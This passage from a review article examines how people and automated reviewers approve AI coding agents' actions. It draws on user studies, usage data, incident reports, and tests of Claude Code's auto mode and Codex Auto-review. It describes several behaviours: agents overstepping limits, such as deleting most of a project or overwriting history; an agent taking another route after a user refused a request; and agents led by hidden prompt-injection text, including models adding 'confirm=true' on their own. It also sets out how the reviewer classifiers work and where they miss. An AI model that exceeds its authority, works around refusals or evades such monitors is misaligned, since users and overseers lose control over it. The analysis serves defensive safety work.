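Fatigue would not be the main problem even if it caused the whole fall in the catch rate. Testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen relatively few prompts. Keeping everyone as alert as they were at that stage would have raised the overall catch rate only from 13.6 to about 17 per cent. Testers may already have been habituated by then, since the response to a warning can weaken after the second showing and professional testers may have approved thousands of prompts in earlier work. If so, cutting the number of prompts in a session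 from 50 to 20 would not restore their attention.

### What changes when the alert shows more

Hossain and colleagues studied the content of the alert. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. A vendor's note contains a hidden instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks normal. The action is forbidden only because the file contains the raw rows, which the agent added several steps earlier and the alert doesn't show.

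Coding agents have a similar problem with commands. An alert for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them, an alert showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of alert. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions, of which six broke the user's rules. A session took about 20 minutes. The four kinds of alert showed increasing amounts of information:

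- **Conventional:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the description and the exact tool arguments.
- **Plain log:** all of this, with the user's original rules and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- **Consent ledger:** the same facts as the plain log, rearranged. The alert quotes the user's rule, highlights the earlier steps that matter, and states their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It leaves the reviewer to decide whether that breaks the rule.

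Each row covers 20 people, who made 120 decisions about unsafe actions and 120 about harmless ones:

| Alert | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Understanding | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Plain log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

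The catch rate rose from 45.0 per cent with the conventional alert to 75.8 per cent with the consent ledger. People also refused more harmless actions, from 8.3 to 14.2 per cent. But the gap between the two refusal rates grew from 37 to 62 percentage points, so people had become better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones. The longer alerts probably didn't just make them suspicious of everything.

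Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and rearranging those facts helped less, if at all. After statistical adjustment, people using the consent ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than people using the plain log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have had no effect on these decisions. The evidence that it saved time, about 5 seconds per decision, is slightly better. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either format.

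The results come from small groups, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory because they didn't register it in advance. The study also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a separate test without participants, the software that generates the statements recognised 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on the ledger could be misled about the other 13, and the researchers didn't test whether people would notice a wrong statement. They cite another 2026 study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

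More informative alerts take longer to answer. At the median times, fifty conventional alerts would take about 14 minutes and fifty consent ledgers about 28. Volunteers also rated the two longer formats as much more demanding, at 43 to 44 points on a standard workload scale, compared with 27 for the conventional alert. Such alerts are poorly suited to a design that shows them often, because people who saw 50 in a day might well stop reading them. On this evidence, the fewer but more detailed alerts of Prompt Flow Integrity seem to be a sensible tradeoff.

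### Fewer alerts, with every unauthorised action still included

The case for reducing alerts is that people will look more carefully at the ones that remain. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came close to testing this directly. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant took the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were needed for the user's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

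One group of 34 people approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model had already allowed eight of the actions and left ten for the user to review, including all seven unauthorised ones. The second group therefore saw 44 per cent fewer alerts but still saw every unauthorised action, which is the aim of selective alerts.

The first group blocked 59.6 per cent of the unauthorised actions and the second blocked 53.9 per cent. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the expected gain. People in the second group seemed to spend longer on each alert, about 12 seconds on average compared with 8, although this may only mean that unauthorised actions take longer to judge.

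*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from simulated reviewers that showing fewer alerts helps only if the remaining alerts matter. Most alerts did matter in Yan's second group, where 70 per cent concerned unauthorised actions, but people still approved nearly half of those actions.

This is a weak test of fatigue, because 18 alerts in a session of about 11 minutes may not tire anyone. The standard for a correct answer is also debatable. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 88 per cent of the first group approved it, perhaps because they read the alert carefully and liked the idea. Without that action, the two groups blocked about 68 and 60 per cent. Participants also lost no real money or privacy.

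A third group, of 35, set their own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as alerts. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the unauthorised actions, and personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan can't say why they approved so many. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask them about this. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well an alert design protects people.

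### Alerts when the agent itself is misleading

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder situation, in which an attacker has already compromised the agent and the user sees its misleading work. Each of the 303 participants, most of them frequent users of AI, completed three of nine tasks with a compromised agent, such as choosing the best job candidate or answering email. One CV, for instance, contained a hidden note that changed the agent's ranking.

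Participants saw one of three safeguards. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as well as "yes":

| Safeguard | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A single notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupts when the agent's output is suspicious | 25.0% |

The interrupting alert appeared only when something was wrong, yet three-quarters of the people who got it still reported nothing unusual. The result depended heavily on how easily they could check the agent's work. In the web-search task, where looking at the results was enough, the share who reported something unusual rose from 9.8 per cent with the notice to 50 per cent with the alert. In the travel task, which required comparing itineraries and prices, it rose only from 7.9 to 15 per cent.

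Users who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, and one said the warnings had improved their "overall sense of safety".

The exact percentages should be treated with caution because the paper is inconsistent about its group sizes. It describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the smaller numbers are right, the difference between the constant reminder and the interrupting alert is three people. The study also measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they refused an action.

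### Why the catch rates differ

The other three studies did record refusals, under very different conditions:

| Study and alert | Share that should be refused | Alerts per person | Participant's job | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | Varied, over 50 for some | Coding | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional | 6 of 12 | 12 | Reviewing actions | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consent ledger | 6 of 12 | 12 | Reviewing actions | 75.8% |
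| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 18 | Supervising an assistant | 59.6% |
| Yan, sorted by a model | 7 of 10 | 10 | Supervising an assistant | 53.9% |

The number of alerts explains little of the gap. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent, while Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45 per cent over 12 decisions with the plainest alert.

The amount of information can't explain the difference either. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so a tester who read one had enough information to refuse it. The conventional alert in the other study left out the user's rules and the agent's earlier steps, which were essential for judging two-thirds of the unsafe actions, yet people who saw it did three times as well as Anthropic's testers. The rise from 45.0 to 75.8 per cent suggests that better information helps people who are already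 paying attention, but most of Anthropic's testers don't seem to have been.

The remaining factors, what participants expected and how often they saw an unsafe request, are hard to separate. Hossain and colleagues asked people to judge actions, half of which were unsafe, so anyone paying attention would soon have learned to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers were there to write code, and the prompts interrupted that work. A tester who saw the dangerous command after 50 prompts had presumably been right to approve all 50. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the dominant risk when violations are rare, and they recommend varying the share of unsafe requests in future studies.

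Real work with an agent resembles Anthropic's experiment more closely in both respects, so 13.6 per cent is probably nearer to everyday performance than 75.8 per cent. It may still be too low, because people take more risks in a laboratory, where nothing of theirs is at stake. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study in which 53 per cent of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did. In a later study, over 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. A developer whose own files are at risk might therefore read more carefully than a hired tester. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which gave them a reason to be careful that a developer working alone doesn't have.

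## Usage data, incident reports and interviews from deployed agents

Participants in the experiments had little of their own to lose. Records from deployed products cover far more people, working on their own code and files. But because nobody planted the dangerous requests, nobody knows which requests the users should have refused. The records are therefore good evidence of how many alerts people see and approve, but not of the share of dangerous requests they catch.

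### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97 per cent. The company doesn't describe the sample behind either number. Growing fatigue would explain the rise, but so would better models or a different mix of users.

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes a rate this high as a sign that many users click through by reflex. The rate can't establish that by itself. Write *h* for the share of requests that the user should refuse, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of harmless requests that the user refuses anyway:

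$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - \bigl[h\,c + (1-h)\,f\bigr]$$

Two groups of users can approve the same share of prompts but differ widely in how many harmful requests they catch. In one hypothetical group, 3 per cent of requests are harmful, and the users refuse all of these and nothing else. In another, one request in 1,000 is harmful. These users refuse 13.6 per cent of the harmful requests, the same share that Anthropic's hired testers caught, and 3 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps because they have changed their minds about the task. Both groups approve about 97 per cent of their prompts, but the second misses 86.4 per cent of the harmful requests.

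Anthropic supports its interpretation by comparison with the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 39 per cent of which users reject. People evidently do refuse when they have a reason to, and a plan in plain English is easier to judge than a shell command. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, and a plan can be poor without being dangerous. Data on how long users spend on each prompt would be more informative, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

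### Prompts that users have switched off

The approval rate covers only the prompts that appear, and many users have reduced the number they see. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule by hand as of June 2026 that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

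Most of these rules seem to be very broad. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as `python` or `node`, which will run whatever code the agent gives it. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who writes a rule gives up most of the protection, or only of users who have written a rule, in which case about half do.

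Other users skip the rules and turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode with no prompts, and 62 per cent of users have either tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

These choices reduce the share of attacks that manual approval can cover. If attacks were spread evenly across sessions and a quarter of sessions ran entirely without prompts, manual approval could cover at most 75 per cent of attacks. Allow-rules could lower that share further.

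Allow-rules and the option to turn off all prompts also make the 97 per cent figure a little more worrying. An allow-rule removes requests that its owner would have approved anyway, and people who have turned off all prompts, who are probably among the least interested in reading them, are no longer counted. Both effects should lower the approval rate for the remaining prompts. Their size is unknown, but they support Anthropic's reading over the idea that users see only trivial requests.

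*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, published in February 2026. Experienced users allowed automatic approval more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to supervise the agent by watching its work instead of approving each step.

Watching an agent is a good way to stop it from spending ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder or uploads a password can finish before anyone reacts. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent said they step in when the agent has misunderstood the task, and only 34 per cent when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

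### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval with that done under its automated reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

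At that severity or above, 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flags sessions of each type. An invented example shows how much this matters:

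| | Manual approval | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 95 | 250 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6 | 6 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Here the two modes are equally safe, yet the shares of flagged sessions match the published figures. This could happen if the pipeline also flags sessions in which the agent attempted something dangerous and the reviewer blocked it. Such sessions would increase the flagged total without adding harm.

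The users also chose their own mode. The automated reviewer did not become the default until August, so anyone using it in May had opted in, and may have had more experience or given the agent different work. Broad allow-rules also stay in force under manual approval, while the automated mode sets them aside. Some of the harm in the "manual" sessions may therefore have come from commands that ran without a prompt, in which case the rules would be at fault rather than the users' attention.

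However, counting by session may understate the reviewer's advantage. Anthropic says the automated mode lets the agent work for longer stretches, and a longer session has more opportunities for harm. The comparison fits the experiment with hired testers, but adds little independent support without the flagging rates.

### 290 reports of misused files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, to trace damage back to its causes. Most came from GitHub's issue pages, where users report software faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its labels.

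User review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the alert didn't tell the user enough to judge the action. A few reports involved both. The model contributed to 168 reports, and the software that runs its tool calls contributed to 218.

Neither category of user failure covers alert fatigue as usually described, where someone sees a clear warning about a dangerous command and approves it out of habit. Such approvals may be underreported rather than rare, because a user who approved the deletion of their own files has less reason to file a fault report than one whose agent deleted them without asking.

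Incident reports can't be used to estimate how often any kind of failure happens, because people don't file one when a session goes well or when they refuse a bad command in time. But the reports show how users can end up giving up a safeguard. One person turned off delete protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

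Among the reports that include whether the user could recover from the damage, 40 per cent describe a permanent loss, either total or partial.

### Sandboxes and undo

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach. It reduces prompts because a command that can't reach anything important doesn't need approval. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

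*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares the default protections of six coding agents. The middle columns apply to the agents' own file tools:

| Agent | Editing project files | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allowed | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allowed | Asks | None |
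| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allowed | Allowed | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the software asks the user whether to run it again outside. The user therefore sees fewer alerts, but approving one runs that command without the sandbox's protection.

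In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was too strict or too loose for the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and project builds, and repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox led users to turn it off. Others confined the agent to a project folder but still let it delete everything in that folder.

The same researchers propose letting the agent make changes freely and asking the user afterwards. Their system, YoloFS, holds every file change in a staging area until the user accepts it, and interrupts the user only for access it can't reverse, such as reading a private key. The agent also sees what each command changed and can undo it. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still staged, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99 per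 cent) and needed less from the user.

This works for files, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. A staging area would not have helped Alice, who would already have received the bad link. The final review is also an alert, and a long one if the agent has worked for hours, so it depends on the user's attention too.

### How products ask for permission

In a May 2026 survey of 21 agents, Wang and colleagues found that 15 ask the user at run time, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let users write policies. None lets users label data as trusted or untrusted. The alerts in Prompt Flow Integrity depend on such labels, so no surveyed product gives users that kind of control over when it asks.

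Claude Code's automated reviewer accepts a list of web domains, storage accounts and code repositories that the user trusts. The list mainly specifies where data may go, and doesn't label the text that the agent reads.

A permission setting may not work as users expect. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended towards one of two extremes, either asking constantly or leaving the decision to a model with little explanation.

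ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked the user to approve every action that a permission setting covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. They found no permission settings at all in its agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although chat mode needed approval to do the same thing.

Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The browser's log is firm evidence that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval, but it doesn't show whether a model or a fixed rule made that decision. Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes reviews these actions behind the scenes, based partly on Claude's own explanation. That explanation is weak evidence because a model can give a plausible but wrong account of the software around it.

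They also had trouble taking permissions back. Once a user had given Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, they found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 permission systems proposed in research, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

### Tools that run without anyone asking

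Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, to connect the host (the program the user works in) to servers that provide outside tools. Under the standard, a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, but either the host or the server can ask for approval. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of hosts and servers and found that often neither asks.

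Of 41 popular open-source hosts, 32 had no approval step by default. Sixteen of those were kits for building agents, whose makers leave approval to whoever builds the final product, but the rest were 16 of the 25 finished applications in the sample. An estimated 90 per cent of destructive tools on servers had no confirmation step of their own (95 per cent interval, 82 to 95). Most of the others had one that the model could satisfy itself by adding `confirm=true` to the call. In live tests with planted instructions, models often added it even when the attacker's text didn't mention the setting.

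Two studies reach seemingly contradictory results partly because they measure approval differently. Wang and colleagues credit a product for any approval feature it ships, and found that 15 of 21 products ask. Yao and colleagues, whose sample consists of open-source projects, found that 32 of 41 hosts don't ask with the default settings. When they paired applications with destructive tools, 60.7 per cent of the pairs ran without any approval. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, reduced this to 47.5 per cent.

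They then calculated how different defaults would change the results for the 25 applications. The first two columns are percentages of pairs with a destructive tool, and the last is a percentage of pairs with a harmless one:

| Default | Runs without approval | Server refuses to run | User is asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
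| Every host asks unless the tool's label says it is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run without a human answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Asking the user about every tool without a safe label closes most of the gap, but about two and a half times as many of the harmless pairs would then raise a prompt. This understates the number of unnecessary prompts, because the last column covers only tools that a text search had picked out as possibly destructive. The new default would also raise prompts for plainly harmless tools whose makers forgot to label them.

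The calculation weights every pair equally, however often people use it, so it can't predict how many prompts appear in a working day. It also counts every prompt as protection, even if no one reads it, a limit that Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Checking actions against the user's intent

Wang and colleagues report that none of the 21 products they studied uses intent anchoring, which they define as having a model check the agent's later actions against the user's request. They also report that "no deployed system trusts an LLM alone to determine whether an action is safe". They argue from these findings that companies have learned from experience to rely on people.

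Claude Code, one of the products the survey names, is a counterexample. Anthropic described its automated reviewer in March 2026, a month before the survey's cut-off. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic calls the messages the reviewer's "user-intent anchor".

Part of the claim could still hold under a narrower definition. The reviewer doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project, and it returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. It was also optional at the time. But for the actions it does check, a model decides whether the user's request covers them, and they can run without human approval.

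Other products have also adopted model reviewers. Michael and Roesner found an optional one in Codex, and Yao and colleagues found that Qwen Code, a coding agent derived from Google's Gemini CLI, uses a model to decide by default. These findings weaken Wang and colleagues' argument from industry practice, especially now that Anthropic has made its reviewer the default on several plans. Their other main argument still holds. A user's request often leaves out facts needed to judge whether an action is safe, and a reviewer that reads only the request and the tool calls can't recover them.

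### How developers explain their approvals

Logs record clicks but not the reasons for them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) focused mainly on those reasons. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Among survey respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. The answers depend on the wording of the question, since 70.1 per cent said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions.

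The interviewees gave several reasons for approving without much thought:

- The requests look alike. One participant had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests again and again.
- Reading them cancels out the time the agent saves. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".
- A deadline is close. One participant described skipping review altogether with three hours left to deliver.
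- Something else limits the damage, such as a sandbox.

Only the first of these is clearly habituation. Someone who approves everything because of a deadline might do so even with few alerts, and someone who relies on a sandbox may be making a sensible choice.

Developers try to direct their attention where it matters. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent at requests they didn't expect. Two-thirds are less likely to grant a request that doesn't fit the task. These habits should help against a hidden instruction that tells an agent to delete files while summarising the news, but they would do little against the bad link in Alice's email, because the user asked for that email.

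To deal with fewer requests, some interviewees give blanket approval but keep credentials or certain commands off limits. Half of the survey respondents set limits before the agent starts, and 52.3 per cent check the result when it finishes. Only 22.4 per cent refuse to give blanket approval.

Refusing a request may not prevent harm either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. Codex then stopped asking and tried another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this was consistent with the refusals. The new route may have been a harmless alternative, as designers intend. But if an agent can reach the same harmful result through an action that raises no alert, a refusal in the logs or in an experiment doesn't prove that the user prevented the harm. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action.

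The survey by Wu and colleagues, from August and September 2026, asked developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four per cent often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other secrets (21 per cent) and highest for using the internet or connected services (36 per cent).

Developers who closely review most or all of the code an agent writes were little more careful when approving its actions. Of these developers, 61 per cent often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, and the gap could easily be chance. This may be because a code change stays on the screen for as long as the reviewer needs, while a permission prompt interrupts other work and requires the developer to predict what the action will do. However, developers who inspect line-by-line changes before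 accepting code were more careful with four of the seven types of action.

Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, because the people who know most about these problems may also use agents in more ways, and some respondents may simply tick more boxes. But the result gives no evidence that telling users about the risks will make them read what they approve.

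Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits. Wu and colleagues also discarded nearly two-thirds of their 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Their survey didn't ask about allow-rules. The 64 per cent figure is not a failure rate, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without a close look can be reasonable.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. Of the 175 who gave usable answers, 66 per cent mentioned more reliable work, about a third wanted to see what the agent does and why, a similar share wanted firm limits on it, and 19 per cent wanted a way to undo mistakes. In the other survey, 57.9 per cent wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity. Only a fifth of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they log or audit what their agents do, so most would find it hard to check later which approvals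 had been mistakes.

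## Tests of automated reviewers that replace most alerts

An automated reviewer can make the same two errors as a person, allowing a harmful action or blocking a harmless one, but researchers can measure both without recruiting participants. Published results for one product, Claude Code's auto mode, range from no successful attacks in 720 attempts to 81 per cent of unsafe actions getting through. Much of the difference comes from which dangerous actions the testers chose.

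### How auto mode decides what to review

Anthropic sorts Claude Code's tool calls into three tiers. The first contains calls to tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and calls the user has allowed through narrow rules. The second contains edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. Calls in these two tiers run without review. All other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one.

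The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is "allow", the call runs. If it is "block", the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before making the final decision.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the classifier toward approving its actions, and the tool results because an attacker's text would arrive in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse on a set of overreaching actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

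Hiding tool results from the classifier also hides useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the classifier can't check whose job it is. It is therefore instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A separate probe reads the tool results and, when it finds text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent, adds a warning to the agent's context. The agent still receives the text.

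When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. The user is notified only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the program ends. A mistaken block therefore usually makes the agent retry once without interrupting the user. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

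### The first error rates

Anthropic's first results, published in March 2026, came from three sets of actions: harmless calls from its employees' ordinary work, real cases in which the agent had overreached, and synthetic attempts to leak private data.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (52) | Synthetic leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
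| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage only reconsiders calls that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a miss. The table implies that it cleared about 95 per cent of the harmless calls it received, and 11 per cent of the overreaching ones:

$$\frac{8.5 - 0.4}{8.5} \approx 95\% \qquad\qquad \frac{17 - 6.6}{100 - 6.6} \approx 11\%$$

Anthropic accepted the extra misses to avoid interrupting people. If false alarms came at a steady rate, an agent making only harmless calls would reach the twenty-block limit after about 235 calls with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

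The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of each version it tried outweighed the benefits.

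### Later tests of auto mode

In August 2026, Anthropic ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of hired testers, who had caught 13.6 per cent of them. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89.0 per cent) and did equally well in long and short sessions. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6 per cent.

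Anthropic paid for this study. The clearly dangerous commands it used were probably easier to catch than the overreaching actions in the first evaluation. If the testers saw the same few commands many times, the 1,053 trials provide less evidence than trials of 1,053 different commands would. The study also does not show how many harmless commands the August version blocks.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Apollo tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.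 Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that the classifier hadn't simply learned Apollo's examples. But Anthropic, which published the results, doesn't report the number of attacks, the effect on harmless calls or who paid for the work. It also warns against applying the 7 per cent figure to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail.

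### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, and a second agent, Auto-review, judges requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI, these include blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and a browser's first visit to a website.

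In an illustrative set of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no alert. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so auto-review reduced the interruptions from 720 to 3.

In OpenAI's own safety tests, Auto-review refused 90.3 per cent of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections. The second figure covers only attacks that run code from outside or send data out. It falls to 90.2 per cent when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

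The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 per cent aren't necessarily errors, because people approve requests so readily. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review can be misled and doesn't guarantee security. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation links to the reviewer's full policy in a public code repository.

### A prompt injection test of both products

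Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | No reviewer | With the product's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

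The test mainly shows that these Claude models resisted these attacks, and the zero result is little evidence of how well auto mode stops them. If the 0.09 per cent average covers the same three models, only 2 of 2,160 attacks succeeded without any reviewer, which left almost none for a reviewer to stop.

The test is more informative about Codex, where the sandbox and Auto-review together reduced successful attacks from 137 to 42. They stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with 99.3 per cent in OpenAI's own test. Some of the difference may come from attacks that never triggered a review. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test also did not include the safeguards in each company's own browser tools.

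The 720 runs were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they provide less evidence than 720 different attacks would. If all the runs were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If every run of a scenario always ended the same way, the limit would be about 4 per cent. The comparison may also be out of date for Codex. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out.

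### Independent tests and doubts

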